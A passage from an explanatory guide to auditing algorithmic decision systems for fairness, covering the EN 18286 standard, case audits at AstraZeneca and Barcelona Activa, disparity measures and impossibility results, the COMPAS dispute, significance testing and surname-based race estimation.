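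EN 18286, the new European standard, is narrower and has more legal force. It sets out how providers of high-risk systems can meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after it was cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament noted in October that this was the only harmonised standard for the Act so far, and that the rest, including the draft on bias, were still in development. ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve the same purpose because the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

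| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop or use AI | Any organisation, voluntarily | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| What it covers | How the organisation manages AI | How the organisation handles AI risks | How the provider manages each of a defined set of systems, from conception to retirement |
| Certification | Available | None | Available |
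| Presumption of compliance with the AI Act | No | No | Yes, for the quality management duties |

Naderi and colleagues estimate that a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already has most of the management structure that EN 18286 requires, but lacks evidence about individual systems. The European standard adds requirements and tests for each system, monitoring after sale, and reporting of serious incidents. It also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the general ISO vocabulary defines it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A product that satisfies its buyer but mistreats job applicants could therefore be of good quality under the ISO definition but not under EN 18286.

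CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies, overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything". The standard is not itself a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms to the law. Naderi and colleagues make this clear, even though BSI sells certification and has an interest in the standard's importance. A certification auditor looks for a working procedure, such as one for choosing a fairness measure, testing against it and reviewing the result. The provider of the US health care algorithm could have followed such a procedure and still chosen the wrong target. EN 18286 also applies only to the provider, not to how a deployer uses the product.

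A certified process is still useful to someone auditing outcomes, because the organisation should have kept test results, version histories and records of complaints where somebody can find them.

### What AstraZeneca found hard

AstraZeneca's board published five principles for data and AI in November 2020, including fairness. A year later the company hired a professional services firm to check its practices against them. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and then looked more closely at selected projects, relying on interviews and documents. They did not examine code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some of the staff, including one employee who said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

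Even so, the audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, or nearly four people working full time. About four full-time staff had also coordinated AstraZeneca's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A smaller organisation that wanted technical tests as well would have to choose carefully which systems to audit.

Because AstraZeneca had no full inventory, the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for closer review. Nothing suggests that anyone abused this, but a department that chooses its own sample can leave out its worst system. The risk ratings were also hard to compare between departments. Research staff, who often work with patients and their data, tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company had spent more than six months writing its principles and another year spreading them, but when the audit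 took place, parts of the company still had not heard of the document that put them into practice.

Suppliers caused the most serious difficulty. AstraZeneca's rules call for robust, inclusive datasets, but neither the company nor its auditors could fully see the data that outside suppliers had used. Asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success." Mökander and Floridi argue that bought systems must meet the same requirements as those built in-house, or managers will have a reason to send their riskiest projects outside. Organisations should insist on this before signing a contract.

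The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and the auditors learned more from open questions and follow-ups than they would have from a checklist. The researchers studied the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects, so it is unknown whether any system became fairer. They conclude that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but not about the effects its systems have over time. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. This is a reason to be cautious about the favourable findings, but less so about the problems, which the company had little reason to publicise.

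### The Barcelona Activa audit

Audits of what happens to people across a whole decision process are rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, published one of the exceptions in August 2026. It covers Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. The data consist of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages and notes what the agency could not see at each:

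1. An employer submits a vacancy. The agency has no documented procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst, and has no way of comparing that person's decisions with a colleague's.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, but keeps no record of them.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, whose matching and ranking logic is secret.
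5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles. Nobody records who was left out.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist without written criteria or reasons.
7. The employer interviews and decides. The agency doesn't systematically collect the results.

In the fourth stage, TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency keeps no record of the filters, so nobody can tell how often analysts used them. Such a filter could amount to disparate treatment, which would be a more direct problem than any statistical gap.

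Looking only at the two ends of the process, the audit found almost nothing wrong. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating everyone else as a man, those shares imply an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, of:

(49.8 / 51.5) / (50.2 / 48.5) = 0.93

This is well above 0.80, the threshold for concern in US practice. But the figure depends on hiring results that the agency collected only patchily, which makes it less reassuring.

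Galdón-Clavell found gaps between women and men when examining shortlisting by type of job. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women's entries and 9.45% of men's, an impact ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 1.010 for lower-paid jobs and 0.829 for better-paid ones. It was 0.758 for full-time work and 1.032 for part-time work, so women did worse in the more valuable jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Women's profiles also went to lower-paying vacancies than men's in 15 of the 20 sectors.

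The contrast, which Galdón-Clavell presents as evidence of what an audit of the model alone would miss, is better evidence for measuring each stage separately. Comparing registrations with hires doesn't test a model, and even a simple comparison of overall shortlisting rates would have shown a gap between men and women of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022.

The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over at any stage, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Possible reasons include a failure to register older people, exclusion by analysts or employers, and a data-preparation rule that removed them. The last seems most likely, because even with prejudice, a few older candidates would normally remain among nearly half a million entries. If so, the audit cannot show how the agency treated older candidates.

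TalentClue's secrecy also limits the findings, because neither the agency nor the audit team saw the matching logic, the weights or any fairness tests the company may have run. A gap in the shortlists could come from who registered, how the software searched or whom the analyst picked, and the audit team cannot separate these causes using the data. The audit can therefore use the five years of records to show that women fared worse in some kinds of job, but not whether TalentClue's software contributed.

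The dataset also has no information on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, did the matching. But analysts could search on experience, so differences in experience might still explain part of the gap. Gender is missing from 24% of the records. One candidate may account for many entries, which would make the differences less certain than the standard significance tests suggest.

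Some of the results for small groups are weaker still. The impact ratio of 0.295 for non-binary candidates is based on 285 entries, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls it indicative. The figures for candidates from outside the EU are inconsistent. The audit gives the group's size as 242 and the share who reached employers as 0.077%, but even one person would be 0.4% of the group.

Galdón-Clavell, the sole author, works at the auditing firm Eticas and used its method. An EU research project funded the work, and its conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous evaluation of systems in use, which independent evaluation providers could support. The argument may well be right, but acting on it would mean more work for firms like Eticas. The data are four years old, and the agency or TalentClue may have changed its practices since.

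The recommendations include recording search terms, training analysts on discrimination, demanding more information from suppliers and monitoring the gaps. They are sensible, but none has an owner or a deadline. The agency could start with the steps that don't need TalentClue's help. Its head of recruitment services could require analysts, within a month, to save the filters and keywords for every search and to explain any use of sex or age. The agency could also find out why older candidates are missing by checking how the data were extracted and whether a 57-year-old can register. Getting access to the matching logic will take longer, and the agency will probably have most leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

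## Measuring differences between groups in recorded decisions

The Barcelona Activa audit had no data on qualifications, so it could not test whether equally qualified women and men had equal chances. An auditor who knows both the decisions and the true outcomes can calculate several more measures and work out why a tool usually can't make all of them equal across groups.

### Measures from a single table

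Suppose a hiring tool chooses among 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the share of qualified people in each group is the same as in Napolitano's example of blue and red shoes. The auditor knows who was qualified, even among the people the tool rejected. Real employers seldom have this information.

| | Selected from A | Rejected from A | Selected from B | Rejected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
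| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Unqualified | 10 | 40 | 4 | 76 |

Each of the usual measures divides one count by another. The last column gives the name researchers use for the requirement that the measure be equal across groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | (none) |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | Statistical parity |
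| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 0.20 | 0.05 | Equalised odds (with the true positive rate) |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 0.80 | 0.80 | Predictive parity |

The impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, which looks very bad for group B, although in both groups a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection and a selected applicant is 80% likely to be qualified. Group A's false positive rate is four times group B's. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified person who gets a job, so this difference favours group A. When a positive result leads to a fraud investigation or a night in jail, a high false positive rate burdens innocent people.

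Calibration applies to scores, not yes-or-no decisions. To check it, an auditor sorts people into bands by score and compares the share of each group that has the outcome within each band. Equal precision does not guarantee calibration. In the example, 20% of the rejected people in group A were qualified (10 of 50), compared with only 5% in group B (4 of 80), so a rejection is much weaker evidence that someone is unqualified in group A than in group B.

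### The identity behind the disagreement

The measures are related arithmetically. For a group of n people, p is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision.

1. The group has pn qualified people, and the tool selects TPR × pn of them.
2. A share PPV of the selected people are qualified, so for every qualified person selected there are (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified ones.
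3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pn × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. The group has (1 − p)n unqualified people. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the applicants, not the tool. The selection rate is p × TPR / PPV, where p is the base rate and PPV is precision. When both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the impact ratio is therefore the ratio of their base rates, 0.2 / 0.5.

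An employer that also wanted equal false positive rates would have to give something up. It could raise group B's rate to 0.20 by selecting 16 unqualified people from that group instead of 4, but precision there would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. It could instead lower group A's rate to 0.05 and keep precision at 0.8, but then the tool could select only 10 of group A's 50 qualified applicants.

### The COMPAS dispute

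This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom tested it in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. Reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their results, with the first two rows calculated from their counts.

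| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk rating. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased, basing its case on precision, which was about the same for both groups.

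Three criminologists, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, also defended the scores in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reported that police had rearrested 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants with low ratings, 53% and 56% of those with medium ratings, and 73% and 75% of those with high ratings. A rating therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups. They objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, and had tested the scores on people awaiting trial although Northpointe designed them for people already convicted. However, the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high ratings as positive, with Black defendants three times as likely as White defendants to be false positives. The second objection is partly a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scores before trial.

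Both sides had described the same records correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to show why they could not agree. If a tool has equal precision in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The only real exception is a tool that produces no false positives. The paper also estimated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one, while holding precision at the White level of 0.591, would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

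ProPublica checked 400 cases in its data and found that 3.75% matched a person to the wrong records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how the newsroom had put together its two-year datasets. The base rates and precision figures are therefore best treated as approximate, though the theorem does not depend on them.

### What the impossibility results prove

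Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves. They consider three requirements:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

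A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, note that if a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average of those who do not. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that everyone gets a score of 0 or 1 and the score is always right. The argument does not depend on a computer, so it applies equally to a panel of judges who write down percentages.

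The theorem rules out exact equality, which few organisations need. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%. A tool selects 390 qualified and 85 unqualified people from the first group, and 328 and 92 from the second. The true positive rates are 0.78 and 0.82, the false positive rates 0.17 and 0.15, and precision 0.82 and 0.78. No gap is larger than about four percentage points, and many organisations would accept that. *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, a Substack essay by davidhoze, reports that Bell and colleagues made a more general case in 2023 that the conflict between these measures matters less in practice if practitioners tolerate differences of 2–10%.

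How much it helps to allow small differences between groups depends on the base rates. With the hiring example's base rates of 50% and 20% and a similarly accurate tool, letting precision and the true positive rate each differ by five points still leaves a gap of about ten points between the false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate version of the theorem likewise implies that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An organisation should therefore calculate the base rates before it promises equality on several measures.

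### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that people worry too much about the impossibility results, because equal error rates are a poor goal. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everybody. Error rates will then differ between groups whenever the groups have different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people.

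For example, suppose everyone's true risk of an outcome is either 10% or 50%, and an agency checks everyone whose risk is 50%. Group A has 600 people at 50% and 400 at 10%, while group B has 200 and 800. In group A, the agency needlessly checks 300 of the 660 people who do not have the outcome, a false positive rate of 45%. In group B, it needlessly checks 100 of 820, or 12%. The rates differ even though the agency treats people with the same risk identically. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard shows at the margin, in how a decision-maker treats people close to the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

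Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the argument to Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. They supposed that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants above a risk of 25%. Under that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain White defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation says White defendants face the stricter standard, which fits only the order given here.) A White defendant with a 20% risk would be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. If victims mostly live in the same communities as offenders, Black communities would also suffer more violent crime.

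The researchers add that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. If police started arresting many low-risk people from group A for minor drug offences, and the agency correctly took no action against them, the rate would fall because its denominator, the number of people who do not have the outcome, had grown. Adding 340 such people would lower the rate from 45% to 30%, but nobody in the group would be better off. Discarding information can have the same effect. In the Broward data, the researchers could equalise false positive rates by blurring Black defendants' scores until they were barely better than guesses.

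One reply is that these datasets record arrests, not "true risk". Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Uneven policing can distort arrest records, just as uneven inspections can distort a benefits agency's records. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting violent offences, for which they think arrest records are less distorted. But such distortion affects precision and calibration as much as error rates, so it gives no reason to prefer either side's measure in the COMPAS dispute.

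Chouldechova has a better reply, which is that error rates measure who pays for the mistakes. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among people who do not reoffend:

difference in average penalty = extra penalty × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

At the false positive rates ProPublica reported, if a higher-risk rating meant 100 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 21 more days than their White counterparts. Applying the same risk threshold to everyone would not remove this difference. Chouldechova also found that the gap persisted among people with similar numbers of prior offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. This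 is limited evidence against Corbett-Davies and Goel, because the mix of risks can still differ between Black and White defendants who match on those factors.

Using a single threshold assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detention might do more social harm in one group than in another, which could justify different thresholds.

On balance, unequal error rates are poor evidence of a double standard but good evidence of who bears the burden of a system's mistakes, and an auditor should report them as evidence of that burden. To look for a double standard, the auditor can examine cases near the threshold. For example, if 30% of group A's files that an agency only just decided to check contain mistakes, compared with 15% of group B's, the agency is probably holding group B to a stricter standard.

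Calibration alone can't establish whether a system is biased either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk scores only on postcode. If Black and White residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones, because they live in areas with more defaults. An auditor therefore also has to check what information the score leaves out. COMPAS, for example, leaves out sex. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time, so a judge who relied on the score alone would be too harsh on women.

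### Size and statistical significance

The standard test of whether chance could explain a gap between two selection rates, r₁ and r₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r is the selection rate of both groups combined, and z is the gap measured in standard errors, the typical size of a gap that chance produces. If both groups have the same chance of selection, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is called "statistically significant". The table applies the test to two employers, ignoring the sign of z.

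| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group 1 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 9,000 of 20,000 (45%) |
| Selected from group 2 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.42 to 1.34 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| z | about 1 | about 10 |

Chance could easily explain the small employer's gap, but certainly not the large employer's. Selecting one more person from group 1 would have raised the small employer's ratio to 0.81, while the large employer selected 1,000 fewer people from group 1 than it would have if the rates had been equal. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would still flag the small employer and pass the large one.

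Looking only at z is no better, because z grows with the number of decisions. With two million people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point around a 50% selection rate would give a z of 10, though few people would consider it a serious disparity. Flores and colleagues criticised ProPublica on these grounds for drawing a conclusion from a result that just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.0578) in a sample of over 10,000. They recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which is good advice for any audit. The main COMPAS finding still holds, because the gap in false positive rates is large, at 21 points, and has a z of about 13. The four-point gap in precision has a z of just under 2.

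The small employer's result is not significant, but 90 decisions are too few to tell whether there is a disparity. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.42, which would be a severe disparity, to 1.34, which would favour group 1. The auditor should add more years of records if they exist.

### The four-fifths rule in court and in software

The threshold of 0.80 comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment decisions. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

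Software mostly leaves out these exceptions. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) looked at seven fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures like those above, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, did not, but at least one data scientist who found no threshold there took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead. The makers of Audit-AI described 0.80 as a legal requirement. The makers of Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, including false positive rates. The hiring tool at the start of this section, with a false positive ratio of 0.25, would fail badly by that standard, although the law has no such test.

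In US courts, an impact ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges give more weight to significance tests, and the plaintiff must also compare the right populations. Watkins and colleagues give the example of comparing women among Brooklyn's firefighters with the population of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. They note that some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad. The organisation can then defend its practice as a business necessity, and the court may consider whether a less harmful alternative existed.

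The toolkits' formula can also differ from the original rule. Some researchers divide a minority group's selection rate by the majority's, whereas the guidelines divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the researchers' ratio is 1.67, which would not be flagged, while the guidelines' ratio for the majority is 0.60.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a bank approves 98% of one group's applications and 95% of another's. The ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which looks trivial, but the bank refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first. Auditors should report the rates as well as the ratio, so that readers can work out either comparison.

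The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines and projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not end disparate impact liability in employment, which rests on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the commission has said that other agencies could keep applying them. The 80% threshold would probably also remain in software and company policies, where its legal basis was already weak.

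### Comparing people in similar positions

An overall gap can arise even when every individual decision process is even-handed. Suppose a company fills two kinds of job:

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Sales jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

The overall impact ratio is 0.43, although women and men have equal chances in each job, because women mostly applied for the jobs that were harder to get. The opposite can also happen. In Barcelona, overall results were nearly equal, but there were gaps in particular salary bands. Stratification, or comparing the groups separately within each job, salary band or other category, reveals both patterns.

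Splitting the data makes each comparison less certain, but an auditor can combine the results. Suppose the small employer above is one of ten branches with identical figures, each selecting 12 of 40 people from group 1 and 20 of 50 from group 2. No branch has a significant gap on its own. If both groups were selected at the branch's overall rate of 32 in 90, each branch would select 14.2 people from group 1. Each branch therefore falls short by 2.2 people, and the ten together by 22. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which adds up these shortfalls and compares the total with what chance would produce, gives a z of about 3.1. That is strong evidence of a disparity across the company.

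The choice of categories is a judgement about what counts as a legitimate explanation for a gap. Comparing applicants for the same job is usually reasonable. Comparing employees of the same grade when auditing pay may not be, because if the company has been unfairly slow to promote women, the auditor would be accepting their lower grades as a legitimate reason for lower pay. Adjusting for prior arrests raises the same difficulty in COMPAS. The best practice is to show the gap before and after each adjustment and explain why the adjustment is justified, so that readers who disagree can see how much it changes the gap.

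When there are many legitimate factors, the categories become too small to use, so auditors turn to statistical models. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for rankings whose formula is secret. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected characteristic that the legitimate factors can predict, then tests whether what is left of the two is related. It will be if, for example, women rank lower than their education and experience would predict. These methods depend on including the right factors and modelling their effects correctly. If a risk score falls steeply with age in a way the model fails to capture, and one group is younger, part of the effect of age may appear as an effect of group membership.

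### Intersectional groups and repeated tests

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects 20 younger men, 40 older men, 40 younger women and 20 older women. The selection rate is 30% for both women and men, and for both younger and older people. Yet older women are selected half as often as older men, a difference with a z-score of about 3. An intersectional analysis, which looks at combinations of characteristics, would show this gap.

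Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands combine to make 40 groups, and the four-fifths rule is close to useless for the small ones. If everyone has a 30% chance of selection, a group of 20 people will fall below four-fifths of that rate about 24% of the time by luck. For a group of 200, the figure is about 3%. Using the highest rate as the reference adds to the problem, because that rate often belongs to a tiny group that did well by chance. If an employer selects three of the four people in one group, another group with a selection rate of 50% fails the rule.

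Ferrara proposes using a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian analysis for small ones. A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about which selection rates are plausible and updates it with the data. For example, if an auditor starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, and 2 of 12 people in a group were selected, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 5% and 45%. That range is too wide to support a finding, but it is more informative than a ratio alone.

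Ferrara also calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. A rough version, for comparing n people with a much larger group whose selection rate is r, is:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √[r(1 − r) / n]

Multiplying the standard error of the gap by 2.8 gives the smallest real gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. With a selection rate of 30%, that gap is about 3 percentage points for 2,000 people, 9 points for 200 and 29 points for 20, so an audit of 20 people would reliably detect only near-total exclusion. Publishing the smallest detectable gap beside each result would stop readers from taking "no significant difference" as proof of equal treatment.

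The more tests an auditor runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If an auditor makes 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no disparity exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a result is flagged only if its p-value is at or below 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and is designed to limit the share of flagged results that are false alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at or below 0.05 × k / 40, and flags every result up to that rank. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags one disparity and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

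A less strict correction for multiple comparisons is usually better for a first audit, since a false alarm usually leads to a closer look, while a missed disparity can go on harming people for years. A strict correction can also help an organisation hide a problem. If the organisation adds 30 irrelevant comparisons to the ten that matter, a Bonferroni correction cuts the significance threshold for each of the ten to a quarter of what it was, which makes real disparities harder to confirm. To prevent this, the auditor should list the main comparisons before seeing the data, correct only for those, and test any surprising result from the other comparisons again on the next year's decisions.

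## Auditing when data on group or outcome is missing

Most measures of disparity need facts that an organisation may not have, such as which group each person belongs to. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they must for mortgages. Health insurers don't know the race of most of their members, because asking is expensive and people fear discrimination, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Error rates also depend on what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way, and a lender has no record of whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

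### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on places. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor multiplies the two shares for each group and divides each product by the sum of the products for all groups.

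Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B, and that 3 in 10,000 members of group A live in the applicant's area, compared with 1 in 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for A and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for B. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is therefore 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00006), or two thirds, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

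The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is false when relatives live near each other. Marriage causes another problem, because a woman who takes her husband's surname has a name that reflects his ethnicity and may not reflect hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names on voters in six states who had reported their own race. It correctly classified 65% of Asian men and 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men and 79% of Hispanic women. An intersectional audit that relies on these estimates could therefore find a difference between Asian women and Asian men that comes partly from their surnames.

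High overall accuracy can hide large errors for one group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied the same version to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and gave each the most probable label. By their counts, 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

Few countries publish the table of surnames by race that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that works from lists of names typical of each group, which might make the method usable in more places. It would not help with disability, because a name and an address give very little information about it.

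### How the estimate enlarges or shrinks a disparity

An auditor can turn the probabilities into hard labels or use them as weights. With hard labels, the auditor assigns each person to one group, for instance whichever has a probability above 0.5. With weights, the applicant above counts as two thirds of a member of group A and one third of a member of group B.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how hard labels can go wrong. A rich area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor area has 30 from A and 70 from B. Knowing only where people live, an auditor labels everyone in the rich area A and everyone in the poor area B. The table shows A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points. The first two lending rules come from the paper, and the last is an extreme case of direct discrimination.

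| Lending rule | True gap | Hard labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich area, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve everyone in A and nobody in B | 100 | 40 | 16 |

When approval depends on the area, hard labels exaggerate the gap, because they count the approvals of group B neighbours as group A's. When the lender discriminates directly, both methods shrink the gap, because each estimated group mixes people the lender accepts with people it rejects. The estimates are therefore least accurate when a lender treats neighbours differently because of race, which is the conduct an auditor would most want to detect. The auditor also cannot assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates, since both are too high under the second rule and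 too low under the last.

Weights give the right answer if, among people with the same surname and address, approval is unrelated to race. An auditor looking for discrimination can hardly assume this. BIRDiE, a method from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), assumes instead that among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome is unrelated to surname. This is often more plausible, and the method clearly outperformed existing ones on North Carolina voters. But it would fail if a recruiter reacted to the name itself, and Dasanaike found that married surnames caused it to nearly double the estimated gap in party support between Asian women and men.

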